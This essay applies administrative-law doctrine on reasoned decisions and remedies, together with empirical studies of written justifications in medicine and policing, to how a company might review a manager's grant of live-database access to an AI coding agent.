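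In *Substance, Procedure, Reasoned Decision-Making, and the President* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Robert Glicksman thinks that the Court in *Ohio v. EPA* confused a procedural fault, failing to answer a comment, with a substantive one, making an unreasonable decision. He admits that the line between them can be hard to find, but a company's reviewers would benefit from looking for it. A reviewer can notice that a question about backups went unanswered without knowing anything about backups, but must know something about them to judge whether an answer is wrong.

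### The 2026 dispute over hard-look review

In January 2026, Pierce defended the strong version of the duty but conceded that the text of the Administrative Procedure Act gives it little support. When Congress passed the Act in 1946, the Supreme Court's most recent explanation of "arbitrary" was the undemanding test in the berry-container case. Pierce thinks the current Court, which puts great weight on the wording of statutes, could make a good case for overruling *State Farm*.

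Pierce hopes it won't, for practical reasons. New presidents used to adjust their predecessors' policies, but now they often try to reverse them. He cites a study of how often the government changes its legal position before the Supreme Court. It used to do so about once every two years, but recently it has done so as many as 20 times in three years. He thinks the country could do well under either party's policies, but not if it has to switch between them every four or eight years. Requiring reasons and evidence for each big change would slow the switching.

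Eric Claeys, replying in The Regulatory Review's *Some Doubts About the Duty of Reasoned Decision-Making*, agrees about the text but disagrees about the benefits. Like Rehnquist, he thinks voters should be able to change policy by changing presidents. Hard-look review prevents some arbitrary policies, but it also lets judges cancel sensible ones that seem arbitrary to them because of their own politics. He suspects that canceling sensible policies now does more harm than letting arbitrary ones stand would, though he doesn't count cases of either. His main example is an order by President Trump that halted new approvals for wind-energy projects. A federal court set it aside in December 2025 because the agencies' only justification for the change was the president's instruction.

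Buzbee replies that the duty is still good law and that the Court expressly kept it in *Loper Bright* while ending deference to agencies' readings of statutes.

A company can write whatever rule it likes, so the argument about the Act's wording doesn't affect it. The argument about elections also has little force in a company, since nobody voted for Bakker. But a grant whose only stated reason is that the chief executive asked for it closely resembles the wind case. The chief executive is entitled to put the migration ahead of other work. That is a reason for somebody to do the migration, but it doesn't explain why an AI agent needs to write to the live tables.

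### What a less expert reviewer can check

Caputo points out that courts usually ask whether a decision is plausible rather than correct, because judges can't redo the agency's work. In *State Farm*, the justices didn't have to understand airbags to see that an argument against belts isn't an argument against airbags. But to reject NHTSA's view of detachable belts, the majority needed a theory of how forgetful drivers behave, and the Court split on that point. Similarly, the security team can be fairly confident when it finds a gap in Bakker's logic, but less so when it disagrees with him about how databases behave.

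A reviewer who checks only the reasoning can also approve a bad decision because somebody explained it well, or reject a good one because the expert couldn't explain it. Gersen and Vermeule call the knowledge behind good decisions that experts can't explain "tacit expertise". For example, an official who has dealt with carmakers for years may be able to tell which executives are bluffing about what a new rule would cost them, but could hardly prove it to a judge. An official who has to state a reason anyway may give one that is easier to defend than the real one.

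Gersen and Vermeule want courts to consider both mistakes, and they don't claim to know which kind of review is best overall. For permissions, though, one mistake often does much more harm than the other. If the security team wrongly turns Bakker down, the migration starts late, but if it wrongly approves him, the agent may damage the bookings of hotels that had no say. Gersen and Vermeule argue that an agency can reasonably prefer the mistake that is easier to correct, such as protecting a species that turns out not to need it. By the same logic, a reviewer can reasonably refuse a dangerous permission that its grantor can't explain, even though the grantor may be right.

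Reviewers also have less reason to defer to the grantor's expertise when the question is about the AI. Bakker knows databases, and the security team should usually accept his judgment of them. The coding agent's behavior on live data is closer to the frontier that O'Connor described, but Bakker isn't an expert on it. He knows little more than what he has read in the company's test file, which the security team can read too.

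### Rewarding tests over arguments

Caputo's answer to this problem is "deference to audit". A court reviewing a decision that a government agency made with an AI system's help would ask whether the agency had done the testing and monitoring that Caputo's dossier calls for, and whether somebody independent had confirmed that this work met a set standard. It wouldn't ask for an elegant account of the system's reasoning. If both conditions were met, the court would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable. It would be more skeptical if the agency had skipped this work.

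Under the presumption, a challenger could still win by finding a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed, but couldn't win just by saying that AI is untrustworthy. Caputo hopes this would lead agencies to put their effort into testing instead of defensive paperwork.

Reviewers already judge some human experts by their test records. Gersen and Vermeule cite research on the engineers who designed American nuclear weapons. In design reviews, the opinions that counted came from engineers whose earlier designs had gone through live tests. These engineers couldn't put everything they knew into words, but their colleagues had seen from the tests that they knew when to trust a computer model. A good test record can therefore support a judgment that an engineer can't fully explain, and the same should be true for an AI agent.

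Caputo himself raises the obvious objection that audits add more procedure. He replies that an agency can use one audit for thousands of decisions, and that checking work is generally cheaper than doing it. He accepts that his proposal would fail if the cost of auditing rose in step with the complexity of the systems. Nobody has tried it on a large scale, so this remains a prediction.

An audit for AI permissions, like the dossier, covers the agent but not the grant. But if the agent has passed tests that resemble the job, using its present model, and someone outside Bakker's department has checked the results, the security team can presume that the agent is competent and spend its time on the terms of the grant.

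### Testing the reasons for the migration

The security team should check that Bakker had the power to make this grant before it weighs his reasons. Bolinder (2026) insists on this order for courts. A judge must first establish that the statute allowed the agency's decision, and should then uphold even an unwise decision if the agency has explained it and connected it to the statute's purpose. If the company lets only its chief technology officer open the live database to an agent, the quality of Bakker's reasons doesn't matter.

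If Bakker had the power to grant the permission, the team can check whether he relied on improper factors. The company's access policy has to define which factors count, as Congress does for federal agencies. Suppose the policy tells managers to weigh the needs of the work, the cost, and the risk to the hotels and their data. Everything Bakker wrote fits under one of these, including the three weeks needed to build a tool to keep a converted copy up to date, since delay is a cost. If he had written that he wanted to impress investors with the company's use of AI, the team could have rejected that reason without knowing anything about databases.

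It would find less evidence that Bakker had considered every important aspect of the problem. His reason for write access applies only to the two days when he plans to have the agent convert the live tables, but the login lets it change live data for all fourteen. He rejected three alternatives to having the agent work on the live tables, but he didn't consider giving it write access only for the conversion. This is very similar to NHTSA's mistake with the airbags, because the narrower option was already part of his plan and his reasons don't count against it.

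He also left out what time of day the agent would restructure tables. The team shouldn't fault him for every omission, but by his own reasoning the timing mattered. He had required an engineer's approval for deletions because a missing table would stop hotels from checking guests in, and the outage on the eighth day showed that a locked table does the same.

The team has to open Bakker's sources to see whether his explanation runs counter to the evidence. The arithmetic is right, and the trial conversion produced no errors, as he wrote. But the trial covered only the reservations with the earliest arrival dates. If all those guests arrive before the clocks next change, the trial is no evidence that later bookings were converted correctly. A program that handles the clock change badly would move those later arrival times by an hour, which would explain the complaints that several hotels made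 on the fifth day. NHTSA had a similar worry about the Volkswagen figures, which came from atypical drivers. Bakker's explanation doesn't run counter to his evidence, but he relied on the trial for more than it could show. A security analyst could have noticed this on the first day by asking which bookings were in the trial and why.

The last failure, outright implausibility, is the hardest to prove. An analyst might think three weeks is too long for building the copying tool, or know that other companies sell such tools and ask why Bakker can't use one. If Bakker answers that none works with the company's old database, the analyst probably doesn't know enough to dispute it. Two good engineers could disagree about the three-week estimate, so the team should accept it or ask another engineer. The team could reject an estimate of two years as implausible.

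### Who could do the reviewing

The security team is the natural reviewer at the hotel company, but others could also review the reasons. A database engineer from another department would be better at judging the three-week estimate. An internal auditor could read a sample of grants each quarter and notice that one manager always asks for fourteen days. An outside auditor costs more and knows the company less well, but has no colleagues there to please.

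Moving the review inside an organization doesn't remove the gap in knowledge. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews regulations, and many of its reviewers are economists. Gersen and Vermeule imagine a 30-year-old economist there, with a new doctorate, reviewing the work of a 60-year-old official who may have dealt with coal ash since before the economist was born. They doubt that any number of meetings would teach the economist what the official knows. The hotel company could narrow the gap by having the outside engineer advise and the security team decide.

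The reviewer also needs some independence from the grantor. If the security team reported to Bakker, or if its bonus depended on finishing the migration, his reasons would persuade it too easily. Anyone who helped him write the grant shouldn't review it. The team has to be able to open the monitoring system and the trial results without asking him, and to hold back the login until it has an answer. It also needs time, because even an independent analyst with 60 grants to read in an afternoon can't check which reservations were in a trial.

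Caputo wants outside auditors as well as internal ones because people inside an agency may share the blind spots of the colleagues they review. A security team, by contrast, has a motive to refuse too much, since its managers will blame it for a breach but probably not for a late migration. Requiring the team to give Bakker its reasons for a refusal helps, as does letting him appeal to someone responsible for both data security and the progress of the work.

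The security team will want its own AI agents, such as one that searches the company's logs for signs of an intruder, and these may need broader access than the coding agent had. Someone outside the team has to review those grants. Bakker understands the systems well enough, but two managers who regularly approve each other's requests have a good reason to be lenient, so the internal auditor should read both managers' requests.

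## What happens when the reasons fail

If the security team finds Tom Bakker's reasons inadequate, it can ask him to rewrite them, cancel the coding agent's login, or do something in between. A company that hasn't decided in advance which to do will probably argue about it while the agent is working. American courts make a similar choice whenever an agency loses a case under hard-look review.

### Sending a decision back and cancelling it

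A court that finds an agency's explanation inadequate normally remands the decision, meaning it sends the matter back to the agency, as in *Chenery*, rather than deciding it itself. The agency can then explain the same decision better, change it or abandon it, and people harmed by the new decision can go to court again.

The court must also settle whether the decision stays in force in the meantime. It usually cancels the decision, which is called vacatur. A vacated regulation has no legal effect, so the agency must adopt it again if it still wants it. Courts take this power from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which they "set aside" arbitrary actions. Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* notes that the government has begun to argue that the Act doesn't itself authorize courts to vacate regulations.

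A court can also remand without vacatur, which leaves the decision in force while the agency repairs its reasons. Shapiro and Murphy cite this practice in defense of late justifications. The usual test for when to use it comes from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), a dispute over fees. Judge Stephen Williams explained in the court's opinion that Congress had directed the commission to recover all its costs from those it regulates and to divide them "fairly and equitably".

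The commission had exempted nonprofit educational institutions, partly because they couldn't easily pass the fees on to anyone else. Allied-Signal, which processed uranium for reactor fuel, said that foreign competition put it in the same position. The commission hadn't adequately explained why it accepted this argument for universities but not for Allied-Signal. The court also questioned why the commission had divided some costs of radioactive waste disposal among classes of license holders instead of among individual ones.

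To decide whether to vacate, the court weighed two things:

- how serious the flaw was, and therefore how much doubt there was that the agency had chosen correctly
- how much disruption it would cause to cancel a decision that the agency might later restore

The commission seemed capable of finding a better explanation. Vacatur would have forced it to refund the fees, perhaps with no way to collect them again, so the court left them in place.

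The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had its answer ready in under four months. Scroggins sent a new fee rule up for signature on July 8 (*Final Notice of Rulemaking*, 1993). The rule ended the universities' exemption, and the commission also revised the surcharges it had imposed in 1991 and 1992. In 1994, after universities objected, it restored their exemption for a different reason, reasoning that education and research benefit the public in ways the market doesn't pay for.

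The test is easy to apply when the flaw is small and cancellation would be disruptive, or when the flaw is serious and cancellation would do little harm. It gives judges little guidance when the flaw is serious and cancellation would do great damage. It also favors decisions that people have already acted on. After the Supreme Court ruled in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) that the Environmental Protection Agency should have considered the cost of regulating power plants' toxic emissions, most of the electric utilities that had challenged the rule asked the court to leave it in force. The utilities had already invested in pollution controls and were recovering the cost, according to *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand* (Glicksman and Hammond, 2017).

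### Does a remand change the result?

Schuck and Elliott (1990) pointed out in *To the Chevron Station* that lawyers who put great effort into refining judicial review are assuming that a court's ruling controls what the agency does next. They collected federal appeals court decisions from 1965 to 1985 and examined what happened after remands in cases from the 1980s. Agencies made major changes after 40% of these remands, a higher share than the writer in the Yale Journal on Regulation would have predicted. Remands therefore had real effects, but most challengers who won one didn't get a major change.

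Jordan (2000), in *Ossification Revisited*, tested the complaint that hard-look review stops agencies from regulating effectively. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, writing in Jotwell, reports that Jordan examined 71 cases in which courts had remanded rules. Jordan concluded that review "did not significantly impede agencies in the pursuit of their policy goals". He counted a case as a success if the agency still achieved its goal. If an agency readopted its old rule with a better explanation, Jordan's study would therefore treat that as a success, while Schuck and Elliott's would treat it as a remand that changed little. A study of remanded rules also can't count the rules that agencies never attempted for fear of losing, and Jordan accepts that review may discourage agencies from attempting complex rules.

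The most detailed evidence is about individual decisions, which resemble permissions more closely than regulations do. For *Remand and Dialogue in Administrative Law* (2021), Walker and Saywell used freedom of information requests to investigate what happened to 239 immigration cases after federal appeals courts sent them back to the Board of Immigration Appeals. The government's files were so heavily redacted that research assistants had to match them to the court rulings by dates and facts, which they managed for 213 cases.

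| Outcome after remand | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The immigrant won at least some of the relief sought | 108 | 50.7% |
| The immigrant lost | 44 | 20.7% |
| No clear win or loss | 61 | 28.6% |

Nine of the 44 lost because they didn't appear at their hearings. The unclear group includes 34 cases that the immigration authorities closed or terminated, sometimes because the person had found another way to stay and in at least four cases because the person had died. Another 20 were still undecided when the government released the files. Of the immigrants outside the unclear group, 71% won something.

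Walker and Saywell also measured whether the board had listened. It discussed the court's reasons in 168 of the 213 cases, and at length in 50 of those. In one case it admitted that it had used the wrong date for a criminal conviction. In another it went through the court's criticisms and respectfully kept to its original position. Walker and Saywell would count both responses as dialogue.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the remands caused the wins. Everyone in the sample had already persuaded a federal court that something was wrong, and more than nine in ten had a lawyer. Half the cases took longer than 1.6 years after the remand, and the slowest took 9.2 years, so some people's circumstances changed while they waited. Walker and Saywell warn against generalizing from the sample.

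A better argument for remand is that it can improve decisions that courts never see. Federal courts review less than 2% of immigration decisions. If a court corrects one of them itself, it helps one person, but if it sends the decision back to the immigration board, the board may notice that it has been making the same mistake elsewhere. Officials at a dozen agencies described responding to remands with new guidance and staff training. A security team that can examine only a few permissions closely could have a similar effect by returning a bad one with an explanation that other managers can read.

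### The same decision with better reasons

United Parcel Service once persuaded a federal appeals court to send back a formula that the Postal Regulatory Commission used in regulating the Postal Service's prices for competitive services such as parcel delivery. The commission revised its analysis and readopted the same formula, which the court upheld. The Yale Journal on Regulation concluded that "nothing changed" after all the time and expense.

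Courts sometimes take the same view when a winning challenger asks the government to pay its legal costs. Environmental Law Reporter's *National Coalition Against the Misuse of Pesticides v. Thomas* summarizes a case in which campaigners wanted a complete ban on using the pesticide EDB on mangoes. They won the first round because the Environmental Protection Agency had misread the statute. The agency then allowed EDB residues until September 1987 on grounds that the court accepted. The court refused the campaigners their costs because the first win was, at best, a procedural victory. A brief by the Justice Department (1999) defended a similar refusal in another case, where the agency might have been able to justify its position without changing the rule.

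But a badly explained decision can still be right, so it would be harmful if remands led agencies to reverse every such decision. The people bound by the postal formula now have an analysis they can check. A remand should be judged by whether the agency could have reached a different result. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could have, since it abolished the universities' exemption before restoring it for a new reason. If an agency's lawyers only reword the old explanation, the agency has probably not reconsidered its decision.

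The share of returned grants that are resubmitted on the same terms is therefore a poor measure of a company's review. The company would learn more by counting how many were resubmitted with a new test, a new figure or an alternative that the grantor had seriously examined.

### What a reviewer can do to a grant

The legal remedies correspond fairly closely to things a company can do with an agent's login.

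| In court | For an agent's grant | When it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stay, which puts a decision on hold during review | Suspend the access until the grantor answers | The reasons have a serious gap and a pause would cost little |
| Vacatur of part of a rule | Narrow the access to what the reasons support | The reasons justify some of the terms |
| Remand without vacatur | Let the agent continue while the grantor repairs the reason | The gap looks easy to fill and stopping would do damage |
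| Vacatur | Revoke the grant, so that the grantor must apply again | No adequate reason seems likely |

Letting the agent continue is sometimes the safest choice. If an agent loses access halfway through moving a payroll to a new system, some employees may end up in both systems and others in neither. The grantor should still have a deadline, because they have little reason to hurry while the agent is working.

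Agencies can be slow for the same reason. Glicksman and Hammond suspect that, unless a court gives specific orders, an agency has almost as much freedom after a remand as it had at the start, and must fit the returned decision in with its other work. After *Michigan v. EPA*, the agency reissued its finding on power plants within a year, before a cutoff that would have left it open to action by the next Congress. But when campaigners petitioned the same agency to ban the pesticide chlorpyrifos, it missed its own deadline of February 2014, and a court eventually ordered it to decide by March 2017. That case involved a petition rather than a remand, but it shows how long an agency can take when nothing forces it to finish.

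Suspending the agent is a better default than letting it continue, because suspension puts pressure on the grantor, who can end it by supplying a good reason. The reviewer should give more weight to disruption for outsiders, such as the hotels' guests, than to disruption of the grantor's own schedule. Otherwise a manager could protect a weak grant by starting the agent early, since stopping an agent becomes more disruptive as it does more work.

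A suspension has to cover any commands the agent has already queued and any helper agents it has started. A grantor should also have a limited number of chances to justify a grant. In *Yusupov v. Attorney General* (2011), a federal appeals court refused to send an immigration case back again because the immigration appeals board had twice considered the whole record without finding enough evidence that two men were a danger to national security, and the government had admitted that it had no more evidence. Similarly, a reviewer can reasonably revoke a grant if the grantor has twice failed to justify it and has no new facts.

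### Agents act faster than anyone can review

These remedies work in court largely because government is slow. Companies often learn of a regulation months before they have to comply, and can ask a court to stop it in the meantime. Even when a court rules years later, the agency can still undo much of the harm, for example by refunding a fee or reopening an application. Some harm can't be undone, such as a highway built through a park, but a highway takes long enough to build that opponents can go to court first.

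An AI agent can do permanent damage in seconds. At its speed in Bakker's trial, the coding agent would convert about 53 reservations a second. If the security team needed two hours to read his record and the agent kept working, it would convert about 380,000 reservations in that time. A remand would let Bakker improve his reasons, but the changes would already have been made.

A remedy for an AI permission works only if the review comes before the action or someone can undo the action. The review usually has to come before a payment to a stranger or an email containing private data. When an agent changes a database, the company can keep the old values, so it can review more of the agent's work afterwards. But it still has to notice a mistake before other people act on the wrong data.

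### Before the first change to the live tables

Suppose the security team reviews Bakker's record on the first day. It finds that his reasons cover write access for only two working days, that he hasn't said at what hours the agent may restructure tables, and that his trial included only the reservations with the earliest arrival dates.

The gap in the trial is serious because it leaves real doubt about whether the conversion program works. Suspending write access would disrupt almost nothing, because Bakker's plan has the agent spend the first four working days finishing the program and testing it on a copy, which doesn't require changing the live tables. Both parts of the *Allied-Signal* test therefore favor suspension. The team can leave the read access, the computing budget and the helper agent in place, since it has found no fault with them.

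Bakker can then run another trial on reservations from after the next clock change. At the first trial's rates, testing 100,000 of them would take about half an hour and cost about $75. If the program shifts their arrival times by an hour, the agent can correct the error before any hotel sees a wrong time. If the trial finds no errors, Bakker gets his write access after all, for the two days he needs it and during the hours he specified. The migration would still finish on schedule.

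### After a deletion

On the ninth day, the agent requests permission to delete a table that looks like a leftover from the old layout. An engineer approves the request with the reason "no longer used", but the table holds room assignments, and the hotels' check-in screens still depend on it.

The security team can revoke the agent's login within minutes, which protects the other tables but doesn't restore this one. Restoring it takes six hours, so the hotels can't check guests in until at least five in the afternoon. The restored table may also lack room changes made after the last backup finished at five in the morning. Asking the engineer for a better reason for the approval wouldn't help the hotels, though it might show why the engineer believed the table was unused and prevent the next mistake.

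The company could have had the agent rename a table before anyone deleted it. The check-in screens would still have failed, but an engineer could have changed the name back in seconds. If nothing failed for a week, someone could delete the table. That would have to be an engineer, because the agent's login would have expired by then.

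## What having to write a reason does to decisions

When the security team sends back a weak reason, it corrects a decision somebody has already made. Requiring reasons could do more good before that, if people choose more carefully when they know they will have to explain themselves. The best direct evidence comes from medicine and policing, where researchers have compared decisions made with and without such a requirement. Some of the results are encouraging, but in other cases people responded with stock phrases or random letters.

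### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for coughs and colds, even though most are caused by viruses, which antibiotics don't work against. Most earlier campaigns tried to teach doctors the guidelines. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a plan for a trial based on the possibility that doctors already knew the guidelines and needed a push to follow them.

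When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for an illness such as a cold, flu or acute bronchitis, a prompt summarized the guideline and asked for a reason in the clinician's own words. It also warned that the reason would go into the patient's record, where colleagues could see it. If the clinician gave no reason, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A clinician who cancelled the order didn't have to write anything.

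The trial also tested an on-screen list of alternative treatments and a regular email telling clinicians whether they were among the 10% who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

A pilot in a single Chicago clinic was inconclusive. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 28 clinicians to different combinations of the three measures. The share of visits for these illnesses that ended in an antibiotic fell from 24.7% in the year before to 5.2% in the year of the pilot, but the clinicians who had to give reasons did no better than the others. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if the prompt made no difference, was 0.98. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the prompt could have more than halved the odds of a prescription or more than doubled them.

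Even the four clinicians who received none of the measures prescribed antibiotics less often, going from 7 prescriptions in 57 visits to 5 in 136. They knew researchers were studying them, and they worked alongside colleagues who saw the prompts. The 28 clinicians together also wrote only 46 of these prescriptions during the pilot, which left little room for improvement.

The main trial ran for 18 months and covered 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. It assigned whole practices, each in its own building, so the control group had less contact with people who saw the prompts. Everyone received a short lesson on the guidelines.

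| Measure | Unnecessary prescribing at the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with controls, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Comparison emails | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |

The prompt for a written reason reduced prescribing, and chance is an unlikely explanation. But prescribing fell in the control practices too, by 11 points, so more than half of the fall among clinicians who had to give reasons would probably have happened without the prompt.

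The effect faded once the prompts stopped. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* covers the next twelve months, for which the researchers used a slightly different statistical model. Unnecessary prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who had been giving reasons and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control practices. The gap shrank from about eight points to less than two and was no longer statistically significant. Unnecessary prescribing also rose among clinicians who had received the comparison emails, from 4.8% to 6.3%, but it was still significantly lower than in the control practices.

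The researchers suspect that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves as professionals. Jeffrey Linder, the follow-up's lead author, suggests in USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* that clinics might keep the measures permanently, since they cost fairly little. A few months of writing reasons probably won't give a company's managers a lasting habit either.

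It isn't clear how much the writing itself mattered. The 2013 protocol by Persell and colleagues gives several explanations for the prompt's effect. The prompt reminded clinicians of a professional standard, exposed their choice to colleagues, and made not prescribing the easier option. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) classes such prompts among the measures that change how much effort an option takes. On that view, a doctor might decide against an antibiotic just to avoid typing. The comparison emails required no writing and did about as well, which suggests that doctors care a good deal about how they compare with their colleagues. But the confidence intervals overlap too much to rank the three measures.

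### Police officers who had to describe their stops

Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), American police have been able to stop and question someone briefly if they can point to specific facts that suggest a crime. New York's police made nearly 700,000 such stops in 2011. Officers recorded each one on a form with short fields and checkboxes. They also had to write the details in their notebooks, but they didn't have to hand these in.

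On March 5, 2013, the department's chief of patrol ordered officers to photocopy their notes on every stop and give them to a supervisor after each shift. The day before, people suing the department had asked a court for written explanations, after ten years of requesting them without success. Few officers probably expected the order, which makes its effect easier to measure.

Mummolo's *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* uses the department's records of nearly 3.2 million stops from 2008 through 2015. In about 830,000 of them, the officer suspected the person of illegally carrying a weapon. The officer's judgment in these stops is simple to check against whether the person had a weapon.

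Before the order, officers found a weapon in about 3.5% of these stops, and that rate had been stable for years. It jumped on the day of the order. Mummolo's main estimates of the jump range from 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the statistical model, which implies a new rate of roughly 4.5% to 8.5%.

Officers made as many as 120 fewer weapon stops a day, but about as many stops produced a weapon as before, so they had mostly given up stops that would have found nothing. Making fewer stops doesn't by itself raise the share that produce a weapon. The number of stops had also dropped sharply in 2012, probably because the tactic had become controversial, and that share had hardly moved.

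Mummolo also interviewed six officers, a small and unrepresentative sample. One remembered thinking, "They're really watching us now," when the order came out. Another believed supervisors were looking for a reason to punish officers.

Officers could in principle have faked the improvement. If they had relabeled failed weapon stops as stops for other crimes, the number of those stops should have gone up, but it went down. They could also have left failed stops unreported. That would have been riskier for officers in uniform, because a person they stopped could identify them and complain, but the improvement was nearly identical for uniformed officers alone.

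Mummolo found no evidence that the order removed racial differences in how often stops produced a weapon. Some estimates suggested that the rate improved most for white suspects and in neighborhoods with more white residents, but they were too imprecise to be sure.

Officers also recovered far fewer weapons over the following months and years. Mummolo can't tell whether the order contributed to that, because the department soon lost the lawsuit and the city got a new mayor and police commissioner. Homicides did not detectably rise. Still, a duty to give reasons that discourages weak decisions may also discourage some good ones.

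### The same department's tick boxes

New York's officers had been giving reasons for their stops long before 2013. Until a court settlement in 2003, they explained the legal basis for a stop in their own words. The settlement replaced this with a set of boxes, which the city and the people suing it chose together so that each would match a ground that courts accepted. Fagan and Geller (2015), in *Following the Script*, examined how officers used the boxes in 4.4 million stops from 2004 to 2012. (Fagan had also written an expert report in the later lawsuit over the stops.)

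The average number of boxes officers ticked per stop rose over time from 3.0 to 3.8, but the boxes they relied on were vague. The share of stops that officers justified by evasive or "furtive" behavior rose from about 40% in 2004 to over 60% in 2011. In one secretly recorded stop, a young man asked why the police had stopped him, and an officer said it was because the man kept looking back at them. Meanwhile, officers made less use of "other", which required them to write something specific.

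The most damaging finding is that officers ticked the box for an area with a high incidence of crime about as often in the safest fifth of the city's precincts as in the most dangerous fifth. They ticked it in 56% of all stops. Fagan and Geller got similar results when they compared much smaller areas, which suggests that officers were not just referring to dangerous spots within safe precincts. If officers give a reason equally often whether or not it is true, a reviewer learns nothing from it.

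Fagan and Geller also tested whether the stated reasons helped explain how many stops officers made in each precinct for each kind of suspected crime. For five of seven kinds, the reasons added little to what local crime and social conditions already explained. They added more for drug stops, but one of the reasons was that the suspect seemed to be dealing drugs, which is nearly circular. This test is weaker than the comparison of precincts, because an officer's reason for one stop can be good without predicting how many stops the whole precinct makes.

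### How a reason becomes boilerplate

Fagan and Geller explain the pattern with the psychological idea of a "script", a mental template for a familiar situation. People use scripts to avoid thinking the situation through each time.

In three out of four stops, the police had watched the person for less than two minutes. Afterwards the officer had to record a reason, and the safest choice was one that courts had already accepted. If nobody objected, the officer had a strong incentive to use that reason again, and colleagues could start using it too. Eventually, officers could tick the box for it just because they had made a stop, whatever the person had been doing.

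A stated reason can lose its value without anyone lying. Someone can honestly call a glance at a police car "furtive", but the word gradually becomes less informative as people apply it to more cases without being asked what they mean by it.

Checkboxes make it quicker to give a boilerplate reason, but people can also give one in prose. Officers who had to write notes could have copied last week's, and people can now have an AI model write the reason for them, a problem that needs separate treatment. Mummolo measured what happened to the stops but not the quality of the notes, so the notes may also have become boilerplate.

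### Doctors who overrode drug alerts

Hospital software often warns doctors about possible problems with a prescription, such as an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. Doctors can usually override the warning, and many systems prompt them for a reason. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

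Two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, were near the top of that range. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million alerts in 31 months, of which doctors overrode 95.2%. To override an alert, a doctor had to choose from a menu of eleven options. Doctors chose "Physician Approved Override" in 43.4% of cases and an option for giving no reason in another 37.7%. None of the options contained a fact about the patient, and most recorded only that somebody had looked at the alert or approved the override.

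Doctors could also type a reason, but they did so for only about one override in 300. Of these 13,461 entries, 68% were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". A few were useful, including one explaining that a patient had received all their prescriptions that day because they were struggling with them running out at different times.

But many of the overrides were probably right. Two pharmacists examined 307 of them and judged 79% appropriate. About 80% of the alerts warned that a patient was already getting the same drug, and a doctor could set off several of these by combining tablets of different strengths to make one dose of warfarin. Replies like "CCCC" from busy doctors are therefore understandable.

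The same habit carried over to more serious alerts. Warnings about drug allergies made up less than 0.3% of the total, and doctors overrode 91.3% of them. The pharmacists thought that only 23 of the 37 overrides they checked were appropriate.

A Boston study shows that people can give an acceptable reason for a decision and then not act on it. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) examined 496 overrides of warnings about dangerous drug combinations. The overrides came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so the results don't represent all clinicians. The reason they chose most often from the menu was "Will monitor as recommended". The researchers judged 121 of the overrides with that reason to be appropriate, then searched the patients' charts for the promised tests. Clinicians had ordered them in only 43 cases, or 35.5%.

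Another 80 times, the doctor chose "other" and wrote nothing, but the researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of these. Someone who read only the stated reasons would have worried about the blanks and been reassured by the promises, most of which the doctors broke.

### Why the results differ

The studies contradict one another less than they seem to, because they measured different things. The antibiotic trial and Mummolo's study counted decisions, while Fagan and Geller and the hospital studies mostly examined the reasons. Clinicians may also have answered the antibiotic prompt with plenty of boilerplate, but prescribing would still have fallen if those who couldn't think of a good reason cancelled the order. Much of the benefit of requiring reasons may therefore come from actions people decide not to take, which a reviewer reading the recorded reasons will never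 see.

High volume can't fully explain bad reasons, because people also write boilerplate when they seldom have to give reasons. Volume does fit the contrast between the Saudi hospitals, where doctors overrode about 4,500 alerts a day, and the antibiotic trial, where clinicians averaged only about four relevant visits a month. But New York's roughly 19,000 patrol officers made nearly 5 million stops in ten years, only about two a month each, and they still fell back on scripts. The 1,718 prescribers in the Boston practices averaged fewer than five warnings a year about serious drug combinations, though they saw other kinds of alert too. These averages also hide the busiest people.

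It seems to matter more whether the writer expects somebody to read the reason. The antibiotic prompt included a notice that colleagues would be able to see the clinician's reason, and New York's officers had to hand their notes to a supervisor. Some practices in the antibiotic trial used the same records software as the practices that Slight and colleagues studied. In that software, doctors could continue past a warning about a dangerous drug combination by choosing from a short menu, but for an antibiotic they were asked to write a sentence that colleagues could see. The medical questions were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the wording and setting of a request can matter as much as the software or the profession.

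Having a supervisor read the stated reasons isn't enough if the supervisor has little incentive to question weak ones. New York's police supervisors received the tick-box forms before 2013 too. But many officers said at the time that they risked punishment for reporting too few stops, which pushed them to make more and gave supervisors little reason to question a weak one. After the order, officers feared punishment for making a bad stop instead.

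Formal punishment may not be necessary. The antibiotic trial relied on clinicians' concern for their reputation among colleagues, which was apparently enough while the prompts lasted. The same approach might not work on a manager whose colleagues all want the project finished.

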